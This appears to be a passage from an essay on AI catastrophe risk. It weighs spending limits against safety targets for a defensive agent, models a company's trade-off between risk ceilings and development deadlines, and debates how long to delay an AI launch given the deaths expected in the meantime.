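If the defences are a hundred times less effective than expected, as in the second row, expected deaths under the spending limit rise from 8,000 to 800,000. Meeting the target prevents this but uses another 990,000 stars, which is still a negligible share. In the third row, the target can never be met, so pursuing it uses everything.

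The best rule combines the two by having the agent stop at the target or at a generous limit, whichever comes first. With a limit the size of the Milky Way, the agent reaches the target easily in the first two cases and never takes more than one galaxy in 20 billion.

Combining them is harder when time is the scarce resource. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly chance of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish each stage of development no more than a year late. In the main scenario, the final system would carry 57 times the allowed risk without protection. Making it safe enough takes at least 17.2 months, even if the company uses all its computing power for safety research, and the whole project can last at most 30 months.

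The company can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, and it would have to be more productive than that to leave computing power for development. Nobody has measured how productive this research is, so a regulator who promises both limits may have to break one of them.

Doing the safety research first helps a lot in this model. Computing power doubles every six months, so a company that starts development a year late can match its original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. Even if research is only just productive enough for the company to keep both promises under this plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed.

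### When one policy serves both aims

Reducing the risk of extinction without causing delay serves both aims. With the figures in the table of waiting times, delay also serves both while the risk is above 18.6 per cent, or above 6.2 per cent at today's death rate. Delay serves only one of them between that level and 0.9 per cent, or almost zero if nothing else threatens civilisation.

A total utilitarian and someone with bounded preferences would also disagree less about the 0.001 per cent gamble if the utopia weren't final. A civilisation that survives around one star may expand later. If its chance of reaching a near-best future is more than 0.001 per cent, the total utilitarian should choose the utopia too. Forethought's example treats both options as final, but in practice, playing safe usually leaves some chance of a larger future.

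Better medicine could remove much of the disagreement about delay. If treatments cut everyone's death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, *m*₀ would equal *m*₁, and in Bostrom's basic model it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to zero. His more elaborate models add discounting and a better quality of life after launch, both of which still give people reasons to hurry. In one of them, with a finished system and an initial risk of 50 per cent, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3. In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine or cryonics, the freezing of people for later revival, would make a later launch better for existing people.

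A total utilitarian therefore has a strong reason to fund that medicine. If the risk is 18.6 per cent, a ten-year delay that cuts it to 6.5 per cent is worth about 2.4 billion galaxies under a linear aim. But about 620 million people would die during those ten years at today's death rate, and no number of galaxies could compensate them afterwards. To make the delay acceptable to them, the total utilitarian would have to compensate them with treatments that kept them alive until the launch.
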